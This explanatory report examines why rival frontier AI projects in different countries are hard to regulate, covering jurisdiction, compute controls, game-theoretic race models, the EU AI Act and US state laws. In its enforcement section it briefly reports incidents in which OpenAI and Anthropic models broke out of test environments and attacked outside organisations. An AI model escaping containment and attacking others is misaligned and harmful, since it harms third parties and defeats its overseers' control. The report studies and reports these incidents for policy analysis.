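# Regulating rival AI projects in different countries: the limits of enforcement and the case for a single project

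## What makes AI projects in different countries hard to regulate?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI project is an organisation that trains these models. It could be a private company or part of a state, but at the end of 2026 the leading projects are all companies. They compete with one another and answer to different governments. Anthropic and OpenAI must follow US law, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI must follow Chinese law. Neither government can inspect data centres in the other's country without permission.

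Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, traces the first wave of frontier AI regulation to national security concerns, above all the fear that future models would help malicious people make cyber-weapons or even biological weapons. A government that regulates only the projects in its own country cannot fully address these dangers, because a criminal can use a model from one country to attack a hospital in another.

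### Who builds frontier AI

The main American AI companies are easy to identify. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) names three that began as AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four large technology companies that came to AI from other businesses (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). The competition for the lead is mostly between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

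China has far more developers, and their origins are more unusual. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai was spun out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain their own families of models. In June 2026 even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model, trained without any Nvidia chips. Gul considers this spread a national strength because China stays competitive even if one or two of its companies falter. It also leaves foreign governments that hope to slow or steer Chinese AI without a single company to pressure.

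Chinese developers are a few months behind the frontier, though estimates vary. As of 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days, measured back to the day when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model that anyone can download. In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

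These figures come from different tests and different models, so they don't show that the gap has shrunk from eight months to three. Comparisons of released models also leave out private ones, and, as Raschka points out, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with those.

Few other countries have leading AI projects. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, ranks France third in the world for the capability of its models, a position it owes to one company, Mistral, and its model Large 4. In late October, Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West. That claim may need rechecking, because Amazon released its own large open model, Ergo, on 1 December. Mistral answers to both the French government and the European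 Union.

Computing power is a large part of why the list is so short. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States controls roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15%, the EU 5% and everyone else about 5%. Most countries also can't pay for the largest training runs alone. The memo projects that the most expensive run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cluster needed for it will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028.

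### What a regulator can get hold of

A government can't regulate "intelligence" directly. It has to act on something that a project needs, or on something that a project makes.

Regulators prefer to focus on compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOPs, and when Belfield wrote in September 2024, 10²⁶ was emerging as the threshold above which governments wanted extra scrutiny. Regulators use compute because they can know it before a model is trained. Regulating a model by what it can do would make more sense, but developers and governments often learn this only after training has finished, or even after customers have started using the model.

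Compute is also physical, which makes it easier to regulate. It comes from specialised chips, and many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, Belfield finds between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates nuclear exports. The chips then sit in data centres that are very hard to hide. One large enough for the biggest training run that Belfield thought possible by 2030 would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

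A government could require companies to report large training runs in advance, open their data centres to auditors and hand over their test results, and it could deny chips to any company that didn't comply. This assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous amounts of compute in one place. Belfield concedes that these controls would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed for training, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

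Data centres complicate regulation because they need not be in the same country as the company that uses them. Chinese developers have trained models on American chips that they rent in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions one reported case, in which Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor, Malaysia. In such a case, China has some authority over the company, Malaysia over the building, and the United States over the chips through export controls, which are laws requiring a licence to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign persons or places. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also required licences for large overseas rentals of this kind.

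Staff are another input, and money and data centres don't seem to be enough without them. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacks a critical mass of leading researchers. A government can vet the people who work on sensitive models, or forbid them to work for a foreign rival, but people move between countries. Of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one.

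Governments can also restrict investment in a project or freeze its accounts. Restricting training data is less promising, since most of it is already public on the internet.

Governments can also control market access, meaning permission to sell in their country. Unusually, this works on foreign companies too, as long as they want the customers. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies from outside the EU that put their models on the EU market. A company that doesn't care about European customers, or that gives its model away on the internet, has much less to lose.

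A project needs all of these before it has a model or while it is running a business. Training then produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They fit in a set of computer files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. Most leading American developers keep their weights closed, so customers can send in questions and get answers but can't download the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and Chinese companies are especially strong in these models.

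Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once the weights are public. People can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run them unmonitored on private machines. If a regulator later orders the developer to stop, the order can at best prevent the next version.

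Closed weights can also get out through theft. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. A company at the third level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the top levels are meant for keeping out states. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached even the third level.

### Where a government's power stops

Lawyers distinguish a state's *jurisdiction to prescribe*, its authority to make rules about conduct, sometimes including conduct abroad, from its *jurisdiction to enforce*. The latter is its authority to make people comply, for instance by searching a building or seizing property, and it normally applies only within the state's own territory.

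Suppose a country bans online casinos from taking bets from its residents, and a casino on a distant island takes them anyway. The ban applies to the casino, and a court can fine it. But the country's police can't shut down servers on the island, and if the casino keeps no money or staff in the country, the fine will go unpaid unless the island's authorities decide to help. The country can still act at home. It can order banks to refuse the payments and internet providers to block the site, and it can arrest the owner if the owner visits.

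The US Congress could pass a law requiring every AI project in the world to test its models before release. The law would formally apply to Moonshot in Beijing, but American officials couldn't enter Moonshot's offices, copy its records or switch off its machines. They would have to put pressure on the company through whatever it needs from places where the US can enforce its laws.

### Regulating a project and owning one

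Some people look at this and conclude that the world has too many frontier projects. They propose centralisation: replacing several competing projects with one.

Centralisation is a proposal about who owns and runs frontier AI, whereas regulation sets the precautions a project must take and leaves it with its owners. A nuclear inspectorate, for example, can license a power station that belongs to a private company. A government could strictly regulate five private projects, or own the country's only project and leave it unregulated. Belfield treats centralisation and regulation separately. Three of the institutions in the paper (national regulation, an international agency and an agreement on chips) set conditions for whoever builds frontier AI, while the fourth, a joint project, would build it.

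Centralisation comes in three forms, and they differ a great deal in whom they leave outside.

**A national project** merges the AI projects of one country. In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would hand over their frontier work to a single organisation, public or private, while DeepSeek and Moonshot in China would carry on as before.

**An allied project** belongs to a group of friendly countries. Belfield proposes a partnership between governments and companies under American leadership. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, then absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Abecassis and colleagues instead propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that can't reach the frontier separately, to free them from dependence on the United States and China. They cite Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory,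 as precedents. Such a partnership would pool its members' efforts, but it would leave the American and Chinese projects in place and add another competitor at the frontier.

A **worldwide project** would be the only AI project anywhere. The definition includes a ban on all others because, without one, the project would just be a very large participant in the same race.

### The argument for merging the projects

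The case for centralisation that starts from the limits of enforcement has four steps. People draw its conclusion in national, allied and worldwide versions.

1. **Rivalry makes caution costly.** A project that takes an extra six months to test a model, or spends on security what it could have spent on training, loses ground to its competitors. A government that imposes these precautions on its own projects risks losing ground to other countries.
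2. **One-sided rules therefore fail.** If one country binds its projects and the others don't, the careful country pays for the precautions while the dangerous work goes on elsewhere. Knowing this, its government will either keep the rules weak or drop them when the race gets close.
3. **Nobody can enforce common rules across borders.** The natural remedy is for all the governments to adopt the same rules. But each of them can compel only the projects within its own reach, each has something to gain by cheating, and no authority stands above them to make them keep their word.
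4. **So the projects should merge.** If no one can hold the rivals to common rules, the thing to remove is the rivalry. A single project would have no competitor to fear, and could take as long over safety as it needed.

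## Why does rivalry discourage governments from setting strict rules?

The argument for merging AI projects starts from the claim that rivalry makes caution a disadvantage. Many people accept that claim and conclude that governments should leave their developers alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this view in *Against racing to AGI* in order to criticise it. Its supporters think that some country, usually the United States, should be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. On this view, that country's government shouldn't impose rules that slow its own frontier developers, and should try to slow everyone else's.

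The same reasoning came up in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in response that a one-sided ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

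That's plausible, but it leaves open how much a careful country loses by having a rival, and whether that loss could ever be small. A simple mathematical model helps answer both questions.

### A race that careless teams can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner builds its AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

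A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success just as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage *D*. The leader has to work out how safe it can be without losing:

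1. If the leader picks safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*.
2. If the rival does this, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *D*. Since success is worth 1 and disaster 0, overtaking is also worth almost *s* − *D* to the rival.
3. If the rival holds back, the leader wins. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the rival values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so holding back is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
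4. The rival therefore holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it picks *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The leader can use its lead to take more safety precautions, but the same lead allows fewer precautions when the teams are more hostile to each other. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. The leader accepts this risk because, if it were any more careful, an even less careful team would win.

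### Rivals, hostility and information

Armstrong and colleagues then calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum always lowers the risk, because the race depends more on skill and a team gains less by cutting corners. Less enmity also lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

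Their most surprising result is that information can be dangerous. The table shows what their formulas give for teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would make any difference, so it has less reason to try. Once a team knows that it is weak, it has a reason to gamble. And when everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races, because a leader that is barely ahead has almost no lead to spend on safety. Close races are fairly common, whereas a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. (With low enmity and a race that depends little on skill, the last two rows can swap places.)

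The paper recommends encouraging groups to merge so that there are fewer teams. It also mentions agreements between teams as a way out of the race to the bottom. The idea of merging rival AI projects to make them safer therefore dates back to at least 2013, but the paper doesn't compare a merger with regulation.

### A safety floor on one side only

The original model doesn't include a government, so this report adds one for the comparison. Suppose the leading project, with a capability of 0.8, is in one country and its rival, with a capability of 0.5, is in another, and that enmity is 1. The leading project's government can set a safety floor, a minimum level of precaution that a project must meet, but can't enforce it abroad.

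| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Leader | 0.30 | 70% |
| Floor of 0.35 on the leader alone | Rival | Just under 0.05 | About 95% |
| Floor of 0.7 on the leader alone | Rival | Just under 0.40 | About 60% |
| Floor of 0.7 on both | Leader | 1 | 0% |
| Single project | The only project | 1 | 0% |

With no rule, the leader picks a safety level of 0.30, as the formula predicts. A floor of 0.35 is only slightly higher, but it lowers the leader's score to 0.45. The rival can now win with any safety level below 0.05, and it will, because at this level of enmity it has nothing to lose. The rule was meant to improve safety, but it raises the risk of disaster by 25 percentage points.

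A floor of 0.7 slows the leader so much that the rival can win while being fairly careful. The risk falls to about 60%, which is lower than with no rule. In this example, a one-sided floor between 0.3 and 0.6 makes a disaster more likely, and a floor above 0.6 makes it less likely.

But the leader's government has no reason to choose the stricter floor. It sees the rival's victory as no better than a disaster, so its expected payoff drops from 0.3 to 0 under either rule. It would make the world safer by giving up the race. A government that thinks like this will keep its rules weak even if it fully understands the danger.

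If the same floor of 0.7 binds both projects, the risk falls to zero. The rival's best possible score is then 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the leader can match that with total safety, since 0.8 − 1 is also −0.2. The leader still wins because only the order of the scores matters and the example gives ties to the leader. A single project also has zero risk because it has no rival to beat.

In this model, then, a common floor and a merger do equally well. The argument for merging therefore depends not only on rivalry but also on the claim that governments can't enforce common floors. The example shows why that might be true. Suppose that both projects have agreed to the floor and the rival secretly lowers its safety from 0.70 to 0.69. It goes from certain defeat to certain victory, with a 69% chance that its AI works. An inspector would have to catch this very small breach before the race ended. As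 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but this is hard to do beyond the borders of a sovereign state.

### Luck, late finishers and repeated choices

These conclusions depend on a very simple model in which the team with the best score always wins, only the winner's safety matters, each team chooses once, and (in the worked example) everyone knows how capable everyone else is. Real AI projects release new systems every few months, and nobody knows for certain which research will succeed.

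*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that also involves luck, so a state with the better score is more likely to win but can still lose. In the paper, a race is decisive if a small advantage in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to change the result.

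They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would help, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible and could predict how long it would take. Secrecy and spending grew. In 1945 the United States went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

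Accounting for luck also changes the finding about information. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied the extreme case, in which even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, unless a race is close to that extreme, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. States that learn they are far apart tend to compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that learn they are close.

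The researchers give the missile race of the 1950s as one example of the harm that secrecy can do. The Soviet Union boasted about its missile production without showing what it had, the US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By the time the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the United States hurried because Sputnik had publicly demonstrated that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. These cases show that the mechanisms are possible, but they are a weak test because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

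Assuming that only the winner's safety matters is too optimistic. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, both sides become less careful, because each bears the full slowdown from its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other side. This case seems closer to frontier AI, where the project in second place also trains and releases powerful models.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams choose whether to take safety precautions over many rounds. Taking precautions uses extra resources and slows a team down, while skipping them risks a setback that hurts only that team. When the prize is close, teams that ignore safety tend to win. Even so, regulation is useful only for a middle range of risks, where society would prefer caution but the danger alone isn't large enough to deter teams. When the prize is far away, society would gain from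 more risk-taking under some conditions, so a blanket rule could do harm.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested a race of this kind on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They put 338 participants into two-player races. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, move one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

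The researchers had expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They also chose it more often when they were behind. Those last two findings come from analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, and volunteers in a game may not behave like ministers or chief executives. Still, the pattern suggests that even a frightening risk may not restrain a country that is losing.

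### Safety rules that leave speed alone

The original model also treats safety and speed as exact opposites, so any rule on one is a rule on the other. But some precautions hardly slow a project down. For example, protecting model weights from theft also protects the company's lead, so a government can require it without worrying much about foreign rivals.

Other safety work does compete with research for compute, and in this case a rule that applies to every lab can achieve less than expected. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that reaches the second kind of AI early is more likely to win the market, but a catastrophe at any lab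 destroys the value of all three.

Racing labs spend half their compute on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule held every lab to the same, jointly best pace, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures aren't forecasts. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

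Suppose a rule makes all labs raise their safety spending from 5% to 25% of their compute but does not limit their speed. The labs respond by racing harder, taking compute away from their customers and putting everything not spent on safety into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. If the rule also set a common limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

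This weakens the result that a common minimum standard works as well as merging the projects. In Gan's model, a common standard matches a single project only if it includes pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance. Pacing is a much bigger demand on rival governments than a set of safety tests.

In the model, if one of the three labs slows to the jointly best pace by itself, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. This is a better result than in the worked example, where a small one-sided floor made things worse, but the careful lab becomes much less likely to win the market.

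### When caution might be cheap

Some people think this exaggerates the disadvantage of acting alone, partly because a country might have a large lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose advantage is at least as large as its enmity chooses total safety without any rule, and still wins. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also find, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that a country that is behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up, provided that the country isn't very capable or that the two countries are only moderately hostile.

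The reassurance doesn't apply to a rival that is both capable and very hostile. The American lead over China is a matter of months, and it isn't clear that this is enough to allow years of caution. A country's lead also shrinks as it slows down to be careful.

Roussel and colleagues model how this could go wrong. Two states each decide whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. Each state's choice depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. In one winner-takes-all example, the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both sides behaved alike. Under the paper's settings for well-informed enemies, the leader will pause, even against a racing rival, if it considers losing control at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The rival will join the pause only if it puts that ratio at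 about 3.6 or more. Between these values, the leader pauses while the rival races to overtake it, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion".

The other reason for optimism is self-interest. The worked example assumed that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, but a government might reasonably think that human extinction would be much worse than coming second. In that case, the race can have a different structure.

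In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, whereas in a stag hunt each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster is high enough. The threshold is 50% if a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, and 10% if it would be nine times as bad. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep, so the agreement mostly needs reassurance rather than punishment. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about the United States and China, whose situation they call a trust dilemma.

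This is a good objection to the idea that countries are bound to race. It gives little support to one-sided rules, though, because a side in a stag hunt holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. According to Roussel and colleagues' formulas, evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race would pause together once they considered losing control about 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. For one of them to pause while the other raced, the ratio would have to be about 9.

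If a government expects its rival to race regardless, even the prospect of an enormous disaster may not deter it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes races in which players carry on however large the shared catastrophe would be. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find something similar in a model of companies. With enough competitors, the companies keep racing even when they expect to end up worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a company that drops out would suffer from the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

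A careful country might be able to change what its rivals do. The same researchers think a company can sometimes slow its rivals by committing itself to a slower and safer path, if they believe the commitment. Gan is less sure. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down a little, the others also slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, but they speed up if the prize is smaller. Nobody has good evidence about which of these better describes governments.

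Whether rivals hold back therefore depends heavily on what they can see of each other's progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research catches up, even without government involvement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

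Another model by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a company that stops can't start again. If each company sees at once when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, and if they trust each other too little, they always do. With a moderate amount of trust, somewhat faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping together works again only when detection becomes fast enough.

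## How far does one country's law reach?

If safety rules work best when they bind every project, a careful government has good reason to apply its own rules to foreign projects. The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 is the classic statement of how far a country may extend its law abroad.

In 1926, the French steamship *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that Turkey had no authority over a Frenchman's conduct on a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey by its president's casting vote.

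The court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. But within its own territory, a state has wide freedom to apply its laws to events elsewhere. Later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions, but the ban on using state power on foreign soil still stands.

Turkey could arrest and prosecute the officer because his ship had sailed into a Turkish port. If the *Lotus* had gone straight to France, a Turkish court could still have convicted him in his absence, but Turkish police couldn't have arrested him.

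The court also treated the deaths on the Turkish ship as if they had happened in Turkey. Governments use similar reasoning when they regulate foreign conduct because of its effects at home. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, recommended that a planned British law cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Such a clause would extend Britain's authority to make rules, but not its power to enforce them.

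### Pressure without crossing a border

A government can pressure a foreign developer in several ways from within its own borders. The most obvious is to let the developer sell in the country only if it follows the government's rules.

A government has more power over a foreign AI developer if the developer has a local subsidiary. OpenAI and Anthropic both have companies in Ireland, for example. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, fines a developer, national courts can enforce the fine against the developer's property in the EU. If the developer has no property there, the fine may be hard to collect, because courts elsewhere generally refuse to enforce another state's penalties.

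A government can also impose legal duties on people or companies in its jurisdiction, such as an importer, an app store or a representative the foreign company must appoint.

Italy's dispute with DeepSeek in January 2025 shows how far one country's law can reach, although it concerned privacy rather than safety. The Italian data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and at about the same time the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's open weights.

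### What the EU requires of foreign developers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the main attempt to apply these methods to frontier AI. It covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer does this when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether through a download, an app, a cloud service or an interface for other companies' software.

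The Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10²³ FLOPs and it can generate language, images or video, though it allows exceptions. The developer must keep technical documents for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there. The representative must resign and alert the AI Office if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules.

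Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs belongs in this group. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and it can try to show that the model isn't that capable. If it fails, it must:

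- test the model, including with deliberate attacks on its safeguards
- assess and reduce the risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft.

GPT-4, at about 2×10²⁵ FLOPs, would be above the threshold, but a strong model can fall below it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a leading open-weight model when it came out in July 2025, used about 32 billion parameters (numerical weights) for each token, or fragment of text, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (3.2×10¹⁰) × (1.55×10¹³), or about 3×10²⁴ FLOPs, less than a third of the threshold. The Commission can still put such a model in the systemic-risk group, but it has to justify doing so.

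The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can also fine a developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model for testing.

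These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to fix problems. In extreme cases it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in September, citing a Commission spokesman. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

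The EU has since delayed other parts of the Act. The July amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mostly concern AI systems for particular uses. The rules for "high-risk" systems will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

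The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, applies to private companies as well as armies. If a developer sells the same system to civilians, the Act still covers the civilian use. A secret government project that worked only for the armed forces would be outside the Act, even though it might be building the most dangerous AI.

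### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions.

The first hard case came from two incidents over the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. The EU heard about the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, as one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament complained (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

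Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

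Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. By then it had sent only requests for information. Nobody yet knows whether it will fine or restrict an American developer under the Act.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

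The AI Office is also small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's count of 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Uuk describes an open letter which points out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' reports about themselves, and which calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those reports.

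American pressure may matter more than staffing. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The EU would therefore also have to consider its relations with the United States when deciding whether to fine OpenAI.

All this involves companies that want to stay in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. Meta has refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories in August 2025. Investigating a Chinese company with no European office would be a harder test of the EU's reach.

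### Rules in the developers' own countries

The governments of the United States and China can each enforce rules on AI projects in their own country. They can search offices, question staff, or order a company to stop. So far they have used little of that power on frontier AI safety.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 doesn't give officials the power to block a model. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027.

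Congress hasn't passed a comparable federal law, but several versions are circulating. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would require large developers to publish safety plans that include the risks from internal use. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that safety groups opposed. Obernolte and Trahan introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

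*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on negotiations over a stronger law, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Developers could challenge a block in court.

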